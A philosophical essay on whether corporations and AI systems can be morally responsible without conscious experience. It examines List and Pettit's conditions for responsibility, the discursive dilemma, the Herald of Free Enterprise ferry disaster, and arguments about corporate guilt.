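# Responsibility Without Sentience: Corporations and AI Systems as Responsible Agents

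## What does it take to be responsible, and where does experience come in?

To hold someone morally responsible for an act is to treat them as open to praise or blame for it. People usually hold adult humans responsible, but they blame organisations too. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, people were angry at BP as a company as well as at its managers, although hardly anyone thinks BP itself could feel guilt. Yet many people would refuse to blame a self-driving car for a crash, and one obvious reason they could give is that the car feels nothing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List defends a qualified version of the idea that AI systems can be responsible, but admits that it may at first seem "far-fetched and unduly anthropomorphist".

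The two reactions are hard to reconcile. If a lack of feeling excuses the car, it should also excuse the company. Holding only the company responsible requires some other difference between them. Philosophers have argued at length that corporations can bear responsibility. Whether their arguments also cover AI systems depends on what responsibility requires, including whether it requires experience.

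### Senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several senses. A storm that causes a power cut is only causally responsible for it. Moral responsibility requires more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may still be blameless. A blameless person or company can also be legally liable. Under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault, a food producer owes compensation for a contaminated batch even if no reasonable care would have caught the contamination. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, as when a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anything has happened to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls this prospective responsibility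 and treats blame for past conduct as part of retrospective responsibility.

The dispute over companies and machines is mostly about moral responsibility for past conduct. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that everyday moral practice contains three conceptions of this responsibility. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, describes the later version of the theory, in which each conception concerns a different feature of the agent. Attributability concerns character. A man who enjoys tormenting his dog is cruel, and contempt for him is fitting. Answerability concerns judgment. We can ask a manager why she closed one factory and not the other. Accountability concerns regard for other people. If you are angry at a friend for reading your diary, you are demanding that the friend see the act from your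 side.

Feeling most plausibly matters for accountability, because Shoemaker ties accountability to a capacity for empathy. He describes that capacity in two ways, as coming to see facts about other people's perspectives as possible reasons, or as coming to feel what they feel. An entity without experience cannot feel what others feel, but it is much less clear whether it could still treat their perspectives as a source of reasons. Shoemaker concludes that psychopaths, who lack the relevant empathy, are appropriate targets of disdain but not of anger that seeks acknowledgment. Talbert doubts that blame depends so heavily on getting through to its target, since people also blame the dead, and torturers they have no hope of moving.

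Replying to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) rejects the division and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, which is why nobody is responsible for their height. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has violated an obligation to somebody. If Smith is right, whether a company or a machine can be responsible depends on whether it has evaluative judgments to defend, and feeling matters only if such judgments need it.

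### Agents and patients

An intentional agent is an entity that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. In List's example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there. The definition is deliberately minimal. List (2015) concedes in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that even a thermostat might meet it, though describing one that way adds little when a mechanical explanation is available. List thinks the description is useful for companies and states, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without it.

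A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also judge its options right or wrong and act on those judgments. A dog chasing a ball has a goal and beliefs about the ball, but it does not ask whether it ought to chase it. A moral patient is an entity whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Infants and many animals are moral patients without being moral agents. Hurting a baby wrongs the baby, but nobody blames a baby for crying all night. List and his frequent co-author Philip Pettit think corporations are moral agents without being moral patients. On their view, an oil company should answer for its spills, but whatever rights it has must rest on the interests of human beings. If they are right, moral agency and moral patiency can each exist without the other, and we cannot tell whether an entity can be responsible from whether it can suffer.

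### Experience, access and function

Like "responsibility", "consciousness" has several meanings. An entity is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that entity. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would have phenomenal consciousness without sentience. The distinction matters for blame because the pain of guilt requires sentience, not just phenomenal consciousness.

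A system has access consciousness when information is available for it to reason with, report and use to guide action. List maintains that groups literally have it. The FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, or fail to attend to it. A university has something like sleep over the vacation, when its offices close, its mail servers send automatic replies, and it responds only to emergencies, such as a scandal in the press. This does not settle whether the university has experiences.

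Such talk makes sense under functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of the role it plays. The belief that it is raining is whatever state rain typically produces and which, combined with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to fetch an umbrella. This description doesn't mention neurons, and different materials can play the same role. List identifies three kinds of hardware for agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in organised groups. A state that plays the same role in thought and action as a human mental state is its functional equivalent, whether or not it is felt. List accepts this account of agency but denies that function determines experience. He argues that a being could, without contradiction, match a human in every function and feel nothing (philosophers call it a zombie), so the facts about function do not entail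 the facts about experience. Daniel Dennett takes roughly the opposite view, that once the functioning is explained, nothing remains to explain. Someone who follows List can therefore treat a company's beliefs and goals as real and leave open whether the company feels anything.

### Fitness to be held responsible

What, then, must an entity be like before blame makes sense? List gives three conditions for fitness to be held responsible:

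- Moral agency: the entity can make normative judgments about its choices, and can respond appropriately to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to assess its choices normatively, or reasonable access to that information.
- Control: it has the control required for choosing between its options.

Pettit set out a version of these conditions in 2007, and he and List reworked it in their 2011 book on group agency, as List acknowledges in *Group Responsibility* (2019). The versions differ slightly in that Pettit counts the ability to act on one's judgment as part of control, while List counts it as part of moral agency. Either way, an entity that reliably judged an act to be wrong but could not act on that judgment would fail the conditions.

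The moral agency condition excludes rocks and hammers, which are not agents, and most animals, which pursue goals without judging them. It may also exclude some people. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who grows up to torture his own subjects. He does so because he wants to, but he cannot see that it is wrong, and Wolf argues that holding him responsible may be unfair. The knowledge condition excuses agents who, through no fault of their own, lack the relevant facts. It requires only "reasonable access" to those facts, so it does not excuse a firm that leaves its safety reports unread. The control condition excuses agents who have no real choice because of compulsion or outside force.

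Each condition has its critics. Harry Frankfurt's well-known example challenges the control condition. Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black stands ready to interfere with his deliberation if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead on his own and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, so perhaps control does not require alternatives. List accepts that the exact form of the condition is debatable and insists only that some such condition is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more radical challenge from philosophers known as attributionists. They hold that an agent is responsible for an act if it reflects the agent's own evaluative judgments or moral personality, even if the agent lacked control over it or could not be expected to recognise that it was wrong. On that view JoJo is blameworthy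 after all, and companies and machines might qualify as responsible under weaker conditions than List sets.

List also assumes that his three conditions are jointly sufficient. This assumption matters most here because none of the conditions explicitly requires experience. Peter French and Pettit argue that well-organised companies can meet such conditions. Someone who thinks that blame needs a subject of experience must either add a fourth condition or show that one of the three, most likely moral agency, cannot be met without feeling.

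### Do corporations really feel nothing?

The puzzle about companies and machines is based on the assumption that companies have no experiences. The general public broadly agrees with this, but philosophers are more divided. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, which List reports, participants were far less willing to say that groups have conscious states than to say that they have intentions without feelings. A later study by other researchers suggested that this intuition varies between cultures.

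*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) argues for the claim in its title. Materialism here is the view that people have experiences because the matter in them is organised in the right way, without any immaterial soul or property. A materialist will accept that rabbits are conscious, because their brains are so like ours. A materialist should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do are conscious, even if their bodies are quite unlike ours, since refusing would be a prejudice in favour of life on Earth. Schwitzgebel then invents two such species. Sirian supersquids have brains spread over a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals when apart. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and can talk with us about Shakespeare, but their thinking is done by ten million insects inside them, none of which understands Shakespeare.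 So a conscious being can be scattered in space, can be made up of smaller animals and, if rabbits count, need not be clever. It is then hard to see why a nation could not be conscious.

The comparison with brains is partly numerical. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of that visual stimulation counts as information passing between people, the product is also 10¹⁴. Schwitzgebel recognises that quantity alone is not enough, since a huge download is presumably not conscious. But the country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by invading, negotiating and taking a census. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, left open whether to believe the conclusion or to treat it as a reason for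 doubting materialism.

List replies with integrated information theory, an account of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. It ties the degree of experience to Φ (phi), a measure of how far a physical system resists division into independent parts. To calculate Φ, one splits the system into parts A and B, holds A's present state fixed, sets B's at random, and measures how uncertain A's next state becomes. This uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y_A | X_A), where X_A is A's present state and Y_A its next one. High uncertainty means that A depends heavily on B. One then repeats the measurement with the roles reversed and adds the two figures. Φ is that sum for the split at which the parts depend on each other least, after an adjustment for the size of the smaller part. It is zero for a row of switches that each flip only themselves. Some evidence for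 the theory is that it offers an explanation of why the cerebral cortex produces experience while the cerebellum, with more neurons, apparently does not.

List expects a typical organisation to have a low Φ, above zero but nowhere near that of a mouse. Its departments are fairly self-contained. Its board could still do much of its job if some members began to act at random, because the others would respond sensibly. And most information processing happens inside individual heads, a point close to one David Chalmers put to Schwitzgebel. Tononi's theory also has an exclusion postulate, under which only the most integrated level of a nested system is conscious, so the members' experience would rule out any in the group. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. If a large enough election ever integrated more information than a human brain does, one more mail-in ballot could extinguish every voter's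 consciousness without changing anything they said or did.

The case against group experience is reasonable but well short of proof. List estimates Φ from general considerations rather than calculating it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that the calculation is intractable in general. Aaronson also describes a mathematically possible number-crunching system with very high Φ and no plausible claim to a mind. That example doesn't undermine List's argument, which needs high Φ only as a necessary condition of rich experience. A rival account, global workspace theory, is more favourable to group experience because it looks for a central exchange that gathers information and broadcasts it to the whole system, which an organisation could have. List objects that this explains access but merely stipulates experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls List's rejection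 of group consciousness too quick, because groups could in principle be integrated enough. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looks for a principle that would let materialists exclude groups. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, considers the principle ad hoc and possibly too weak to exclude existing groups. Even Pettit has endorsed a mild kind of group consciousness, though Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) finds it unclear whether he means experience.

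Most writers on corporate responsibility nevertheless grant that companies feel nothing, and they can do so without settling the metaphysics. Schwitzgebel's numbers are for a country of 300 million people and would be far smaller for a firm of two hundred. Even if a company had some sort of experience, that would not amount to remorse, and Schwitzgebel advises against claiming to know what, if anything, it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo. Above all, the defenders of corporate responsibility base their case on what companies can do, so their case would still hold if companies turned out to have experiences. But they would lose their best-known example of a responsible agent that feels nothing, which an argument from companies to unfeeling machines needs.

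## Why might a corporation be responsible in its own right?

The modern defence of corporate responsibility begins with the American philosopher Peter French. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he argued that a company can act intentionally because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This structure consists of an organisational chart, which sets out the company's posts and their levels of authority, and a set of rules (procedures and policies) for recognising which decisions count as the company's own.

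French's example was three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They read reports from lower departments and vote in favour. Even if one of them votes yes only because he hopes for promotion, we can redescribe the vote as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for Gulf Oil's reasons, provided it follows the company's procedures and fits its policies. French took from Donald Davidson the idea that someone is the agent of an event if, under some true description, they did it intentionally. The vote can therefore be an intentional act of each executive and also of the company. If the executives had made the same deal privately over dinner, it would not have gone through the company's procedures, and only they would have acted.

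French also distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. The people waiting at a bus stop are an aggregate, so blaming them means blaming each of them. A company is a conglomerate, and it stays the same company as its staff come and go. Blaming it is therefore not the same as blaming a particular set of people.

John Danley objected that the decision structure French describes does not reflect how companies actually make decisions. French can reply that only the rules people follow count, but then we need to look inside a company before calling its acts intentional. It is also unclear whether a rule for redescribing acts can create a new agent. For example, British prosecutors bring cases in the name of the Crown, but nobody infers that the monarch decided to prosecute.

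French claimed that companies are "full-fledged" moral persons. Thomas Donaldson replied in 1982 that they lack important human capacities, such as the ability to pursue their own happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, French gave up the claim about persons in 1995 but still held that companies are moral agents. This change did little to weaken his case for corporate responsibility, because that case requires only agency.

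### Is corporate agency just a figure of speech?

Anthony Quinton thought so. In 1975 he wrote that ascribing beliefs to a group is "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of ascribing them to its members. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. List agrees about the working class, which is too loosely organised to be an agent, but offers an argument that some groups are different. It has two premises:

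1. We cannot explain the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for thinking that these groups really are intentional agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists model a firm as maximising its expected profit in the light of its beliefs about the market. Cold War theorists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players with aims and with expectations about each other's moves. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. The premise doesn't cover every group. Treating the pedestrians on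 a street as one agent explains nothing, and when workers strike together, the agents are the individual workers. A company with internal disagreements still counts as an agent, so long as observers need to treat it as one to make sense of what it does.

The second premise applies a standard from science to companies. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional, because a better theory might not need the property, or there might be a special reason to doubt the current theory.

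Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, takes her alternative to group agents from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. On his account, early humans learned to hunt with partners, each knowing both roles. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew, people began to follow norms that everyone in their culture could expect everyone else to know. Spiegel argues that this explains cooperation entirely through individuals who synchronise their intentions. She accepts that talk of group agents is shorter, but thinks this is no evidence that they exist. She points out that the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler to apply than statistical mechanics, yet reduce to it completely.

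This comparison helps List in one respect. When physicists explained temperature as the motion of molecules, they did not conclude that nothing has a temperature. Likewise, a company could be a real agent even if a long enough account of its members would explain everything it does. But Spiegel is right that an explanation can be convenient without being indispensable. If "indispensable" means that no other explanation is possible even in principle, nobody has shown that the first premise is true. If it means that social scientists currently have no workable alternative, the premise is plausible for firms and states, but it supports at most a provisional conclusion.

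### How a group can reach a judgment that no member holds

A puzzle known as the discursive dilemma shows that a group's judgments need not match those of most of its members, which makes Quinton's translation easier to resist. List uses an example that goes back to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager (1986). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if he did the action, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

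| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Votes for "yes" | Premise-based procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do the action? | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | 0 of 3 | **Yes** |

Every judge is consistent, because each denies one premise and therefore denies liability. But if the court decided all four questions by majority vote, it would accept all three premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

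Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on the three premises and derive the verdict from the results. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable, although all three judges think he is not. If they voted on liability alone, they would clear him unanimously but would have no agreed explanation. The same judges with the same opinions can therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on the procedure.

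A company's three directors might be willing to close a safety programme only if it is ineffective, expensive and not required by law. Each director rejects a different one of these claims, so each wants to keep the programme. But if they vote on each claim separately, every claim passes two to one and the company closes the programme. If an accident follows, no director will have thought the closure was right.

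You might suspect that majority rule is to blame. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is more general. Take a group of at least two people who must judge two independent propositions, *p* and *q*, their conjunction "*p* and *q*", and the negations of all three. No method of combining their judgments satisfies all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of complete and consistent judgments that the members might hold.
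- Collective rationality: the group's own judgments are complete and consistent. For each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation, and its judgments never contradict each other.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

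The proof is short for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it, so the group must treat propositions with equal support alike. Suppose Ann accepts both *p* and *q*, Ben accepts only *p*, and Cara accepts only *q*. Then *p* has two supporters (Ann and Ben), as do *q* (Ann and Cara) and "not both *p* and *q*" (Ben and Cara). If the group accepts all three propositions, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*", which is also a contradiction. In a group with an even number of members, if half accept *p* and half reject it, *p* and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

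A group that wants to be rational in every case therefore has to give something up. Letting one member decide everything violates anonymity. Voting only on the conclusion leaves the group without judgments on the premises. A group could also abandon universal domain and hope that its members never disagree in a way that makes the majority's judgments inconsistent. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since it settles premises by voting and conclusions by inference. This option allows the group to hold a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit, quoted by Spiegel, conclude that a group agent must develop "a mind of its own".

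Spiegel finds this conclusion unwarranted. She argues that one could just as well say that the members have failed to form a group, or that they could relax the conditions until they get a result they can all accept. She has a point, because a theorem about combining judgments cannot by itself establish that minds exist. List and Pettit also accept that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, which means that the attitudes cannot change unless the contributions do. In the court, the judges' votes on the premises completely determine the verdict, so the court is independent only of what its members think about liability. This is less than "a mind of its own" suggests, but it is enough to refute Quinton's translation in this case, because "The court finds the defendant liable" cannot mean that most of the judges find the defendant liable.

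Perhaps we could still divide the court's responsibility among the judges. List considers two ways of doing so. First, we might hold people responsible for the difference they made. But if seven directors approve a dangerous plan by five votes to two, no single vote made a difference, so all five would escape responsibility. Under a better test, which legal theorists call NESS, people count as contributors if their action was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any four votes were enough to approve the plan, and each of the five was necessary to some set of four, so all five directors contributed. Second, we might hold people responsible if they knowingly voted for the outcome. That works for the seven directors but not for the three judges, none of whom voted for liability.

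The judges still bear some responsibility, because they voted for the premises and presumably knew how the court would use their votes. List accepts that people can be responsible for enacting a group's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation that makes them. He denies only that these individual shares always add up to the group's responsibility.

### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

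The best-known real case in this literature involves a British car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. It left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded, and capsized within minutes. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, reports 193 deaths, 188 of which the official inquiry had confirmed.

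The assistant boatswain should have closed the doors but was asleep in his cabin. The inquiry put more of the blame on his supervisors and on a general culture of sloppiness in the company, Townsend Thoresen, according to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The inquiry's judge, Barry Sheen, singled out the captain, the first officer and the assistant boatswain. But he also found "staggering complacency" at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*.

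The company had received warnings. Between June 1985 and October 1986, three of its captains asked for a bridge indicator to show whether the doors were closed. *The MV Herald of Free Enterprise Capsized 30 Years Ago*, a post on a seafarers' forum, quotes the managers' replies from the inquiry's report. One asked whether the captains needed an indicator to tell them the storekeeper was "awake and sober". Another thought the company was already paying someone to do the job.

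In 1990 the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), stood trial for manslaughter along with seven individuals. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but under English law at the time it was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind was personally guilty. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the case collapsed. A legal commentator whom Pettit quotes complained that the need to find a liable individual had prevented the law from "attaching any significance to the organizational sloppiness".

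Pettit discusses the disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and argues that holding a company responsible as well as its members is not redundant, because the members may have excuses that the company lacks. For example, an employee may have no idea how a small omission will combine with other people's omissions, while the company has reports from all of them. The company can then be fully fit to be held responsible even though no member is.

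The ferry case supports only part of this. It shows that a legal test aimed at individuals can miss a failure of organisation, but not that every individual was free of moral blame. The inquiry named three crew members, and the managers who mocked the captains' requests look blameworthy too. We also can't infer that the company was responsible merely because individual blame seems to fall short of the harm, an inference that List himself rejects as invalid. The memos are better evidence of the company's responsibility. They show that the captains' request for an indicator reached the company through its normal channels, and that the company refused because it already employed someone to close the doors. It therefore had both the information and a way of weighing it. A company too disorganised to obtain or weigh such information would be a worse target for blame, because it might not qualify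 as a moral agent.

### Are companies at the mercy of their members?

Managers wrote those memos, and a company can act only through people. Many critics think this undermines its responsibility even if it is an agent. In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that agents are morally responsible only for what they bring about through a body they directly control. A company has no such body, and the people who type its letters and sail its ships control their own movements, so they are the ones responsible for those movements.

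In 2007, the Finnish philosopher Pekka Mäkelä argued on grounds of fairness that collective agents are "too much at the mercy of their constitutive individual members" to be responsible in their own right. Bhargava and Velasquez turn this into a dilemma in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019). They grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs, intentions and every other capacity that responsibility requires. When a company seems to have done something wrong, either some of the members who brought it about are morally responsible, or none is.

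Suppose some of a company's members are responsible for a wrong it committed. According to Bhargava and Velasquez, the company's intentions then came from those members, and it had no way to reject those intentions. They compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he can only do what the neuroscientist wants. We would excuse that person, and they think we should excuse the company in nearly every such case.

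Now suppose that none of the members is responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that we then have no grounds for treating the company as the author of the act. If someone defaces a painting in a museum, you are not guilty just because you were there, are capable of vandalism and wanted it to happen. In another of their examples, a Mafia boss plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms picks up a loaded gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the rival dead. The toddler caused the death but is not to blame for it. Although the boss wanted his rival dead, he did not commit murder, because his intention did not produce the shot. Defenders of corporate responsibility need to show that the company's intention produced what its employees did, and produced it in the right way. Bhargava and Velasquez add that defenders can't show this by saying that the company ordered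 its employees to act, because the members who receive the orders are also the ones whose attitudes make up the company's decision.

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit reply to the first half of the dilemma by arguing that a company and its employees can control the same act at different levels. They compare this to a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule broke the glass, but the heat of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. In their terms, the temperature "programmed for" the crack and the molecule implemented it. Similarly, a company's policy can ensure that somebody sends out the dismissal letters, while a particular clerk sends them. If the clerk had refused, a colleague would have sent them, but nobody would have done so under a different policy. List now prefers a slightly different account, on which the company has control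 if its intentional state was the difference-maker for the act, but this example satisfies both accounts.

If control operates at two levels, a company and its clerk can both control the same outcome. This does not fully answer Mäkelä's objection that companies are like puppets. Responsibility must require more control than programming for an outcome, since hot water programs for the cracking of a flask and nobody blames the water. Kendy Hess supplied part of what is missing in *The Free Will of Corporations* (2014). She argued that some companies, unlike puppets, act from their own commitments and through their own mechanisms, which respond to reasons. For instance, a bank's lending process approves some applicants whom it would have turned down if their credit records had been worse. The process belongs to the bank and keeps working in much the same way after every loan officer has been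 replaced.

The comparison with the evil neuroscientist now looks weaker. The neuroscientist is an outsider who bypasses the victim's own way of making decisions, whereas directors who follow the company's procedures are its way of making decisions. Bhargava and Velasquez themselves describe a racist organisation whose members all renounce racism, and say that these members would begin to remove its racist policies. But until they finished, the policies could keep producing decisions that no member wanted. This would be impossible if companies simply did whatever their members currently wanted.

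Mäkelä's objection is much stronger for some companies than for others. If a single owner makes every decision and changes the rules at will, that person controls the company completely, and there is little point in blaming it separately. Even in a large firm, a determined board can rewrite the policies in a way that nobody can rewrite another adult's character. But the board has to work through the company's own procedures to pass resolutions, persuade managers and retrain staff, and the people in charge of large organisations often struggle to control them.

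In the other half of the dilemma, no member is responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a company's bad attitudes are not enough here. But the closure of the safety programme is quite unlike the shooting at the wedding, because the directors' votes produce the company's decision, the decision produces an instruction, and an employee shuts the programme down because of that instruction. Bhargava and Velasquez's complaint about orders also has little force in this case, since the person who shuts down the programme need not be a director, and no director favoured the decision she carries out.

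Bhargava and Velasquez also object that existing theories do not allow for corporate excuses. Suppose a foreign government had planted a mole in BP and the mole had caused the oil spill. BP would surely not be to blame, but they doubt that defenders of corporate responsibility can explain why. On List's view, BP lacked control over the spill because the spill did not result from BP's intentional states. They also demand an example in which a company has an excuse even though its members' attitudes do not fully capture its own. We can construct one by changing the case of the three directors. Suppose an inspector had forged the safety data, and no reasonable check would have exposed the forgery. The company still closes the programme based on a conclusion that no director holds, but it now has an excuse because it lacked reasonable access to the truth.

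Individualists have other arguments. Velasquez has warned that people who see a company as a whole person with a group mind may come to think they can sacrifice its members for its sake. This is a reason to be careful about what we owe companies, but it has little bearing on whether they can do wrong. David Rönnegard raises a more basic objection in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), where he denies that companies can form intentions at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he may be right if an intention has to be a mental state. But if an intention is whatever plays a certain role in planning and action, a company can have one. Bhargava and Velasquez set this dispute aside by granting that companies have the right capacities, but individualists need not grant this. They can accept everything in the table of judges and still deny that a verdict reached this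 way is anybody's judgment.

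## Can something that feels nothing understand moral reasons?

Individualists who deny that the court's verdict is anybody's judgment need to say what the court lacks, and a common answer is conscious experience. A ferry company can adopt a rule that the bow doors must be shut before sailing, and its staff can follow it. But perhaps the company cannot understand why drowning is bad, because nothing has ever felt bad to it.

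In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) calls the general version of this thought, that nothing can be a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, the consciousness requirement. If the requirement is true, a company or machine that feels nothing is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

The requirement is a claim about what an entity is capable of, and not about each of its acts. Drivers often press the brake without being aware of it, but they are still capable of experience, so they are no counterexample. The requirement also goes beyond access consciousness, which Semler agrees that every moral agent needs. Strictly speaking, any experience would satisfy it, but its defenders usually have pain and felt emotion in mind, so most of their arguments would show, if they worked, that moral agents must be sentient. They argue for it in three main ways:

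- From understanding: an entity that has never felt anything bad cannot really understand why it is wrong to hurt people.
- From caring: an entity to which nothing feels good or bad cannot care about anyone, so moral considerations cannot move it.
- From guilt: an entity that cannot feel guilty cannot hold itself responsible, or respond properly when others blame it.

Each argument starts from something that feelings do for human beings. Fear, for example, keeps us away from cliff edges. But a cleaning robot can use a sensor to keep away from the top of the stairs without being afraid, so staying safe requires only something that does the job of fear. To support the consciousness requirement, an argument has to show that an unfelt state doing the same job as a feeling would not be enough for moral agency.

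### What corporate guilt would consist of

The argument from guilt grew out of the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson drew attention to the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and guilt, through which people hold each other and themselves responsible. If you resent a neighbour for poisoning your tree, you think badly of him, but you also expect him to recognise the wrong and feel guilty about it. Many later philosophers have concluded that only someone capable of guilt can be fully accountable.

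Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, take no stand on whether this is right. They argue that even if it is, some companies qualify. Their strategy has three steps:

1. Describe a mental state by its function, as functionalists do.
2. Argue that moral agency requires only that function.
3. Show that a company can have a state with that function.

Björnsson and Hess begin with belief and desire. Their example is Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Its directors vote to start making steel additives, in an environmentally responsible way if possible. They reason from Acme's aims rather than their own, so Acme can adopt the plan even if no director personally cares about steel additives or the environment. The plan then guides what employees do, and Acme revises it when circumstances change.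 Björnsson and Hess think such a plan is as good as an intention for the purposes of rational agency.

They start their account of guilt with a list of features. People who feel guilty believe that they are to blame for something bad, because they acted from ill will or without proper regard for others. They focus on what they did, and feel sad and perhaps angry with themselves. They tend to express regret, accept treatment that they would otherwise find disrespectful, compensate their victims and change their ways. They do these things at least partly because they are to blame, not just to get out of trouble.

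Björnsson and Hess draw on the work of the philosopher Paul Russell to identify two of these features that a moral agent might need and a company might lack. Guilt gives people a direct motive to put things right, whereas someone who only knew they were to blame might do nothing unless threatened. Guilt also keeps moral considerations in view when other matters compete for attention. Russell compares people without such feelings to people who cannot feel fear when they are in danger.

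Suppose a competitor called B-Corp accuses Acme of polluting the river beside its plant, causing a public outcry. A quick investigation finds that Acme's new production line uses the chemicals in question and lacks certain safety measures, and the board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes, and begins the long, expensive process of assessing the damage for cleanup. Employees become more careful, their colleagues encourage them, and the new habits become a norm. All this could happen even if every member of Acme privately thought the accusation was false. If the consultant later discovers that B-Corp polluted the river, Acme withdraws its apologies and publicly blames B-Corp, which is the corporate counterpart of indignation.

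Acme can use policies, promotions and penalties to keep its staff focused on the river, just as it does to keep them focused on profit. It can also give more authority to people who are good at noticing moral problems. It may apologise simply because its settled position is that those who cause harm should apologise. It may have first adopted that position to protect its image. But humans may also have evolved a readiness to make amends because it was useful, as Björnsson and Hess point out, and we don't conclude that everyone who makes amends is being strategic.

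The Acme example would be more convincing without the publicity. Acme acts after an outcry and advertises its donations, as a company that cared only about its reputation would. A better test would be a leak that nobody outside Acme knew about. If Acme's policies led it to tell the people downstream and pay them, at a cost it could have avoided, its recognition of the harm would be prompting it to act, as guilt prompts a conscientious person. Corporate organisation doesn't rule this out, although not every company has the necessary mechanisms.

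Björnsson and Hess stress that their conclusion is conditional. If their strategy shows that companies have functional equivalents of belief and desire, it also shows that companies can have functional equivalents of guilt and indignation. They only sketch the case for corporate belief and desire, and they assume without much argument that some real companies work roughly as Acme does. Readers who find corporate guilt absurd can therefore conclude that companies have no beliefs either. It is harder to accept corporate belief and reject corporate guilt, because that requires explaining why function is enough for belief but not for guilt, and the obvious explanation is that guilt is painful to feel.

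### Does guilt have to hurt?

Björnsson and Hess deny that an agent must be able to feel pain to be a proper target of indignation. In their view, the right motives and the right sensitivity are enough. They add that indignant people want offenders to feel pain because pain is disruptive and unwelcome, and that a guilty company goes through something similar. Once Acme decides to give the river more weight, the decision clashes with habits and plans based on its old priorities, and Acme has a motive to end the clash. This comparison is weak. A company replacing its computer system also faces disruption it wants to end, and nobody would accept that as a substitute for remorse. So their case depends on denying that pain is necessary.

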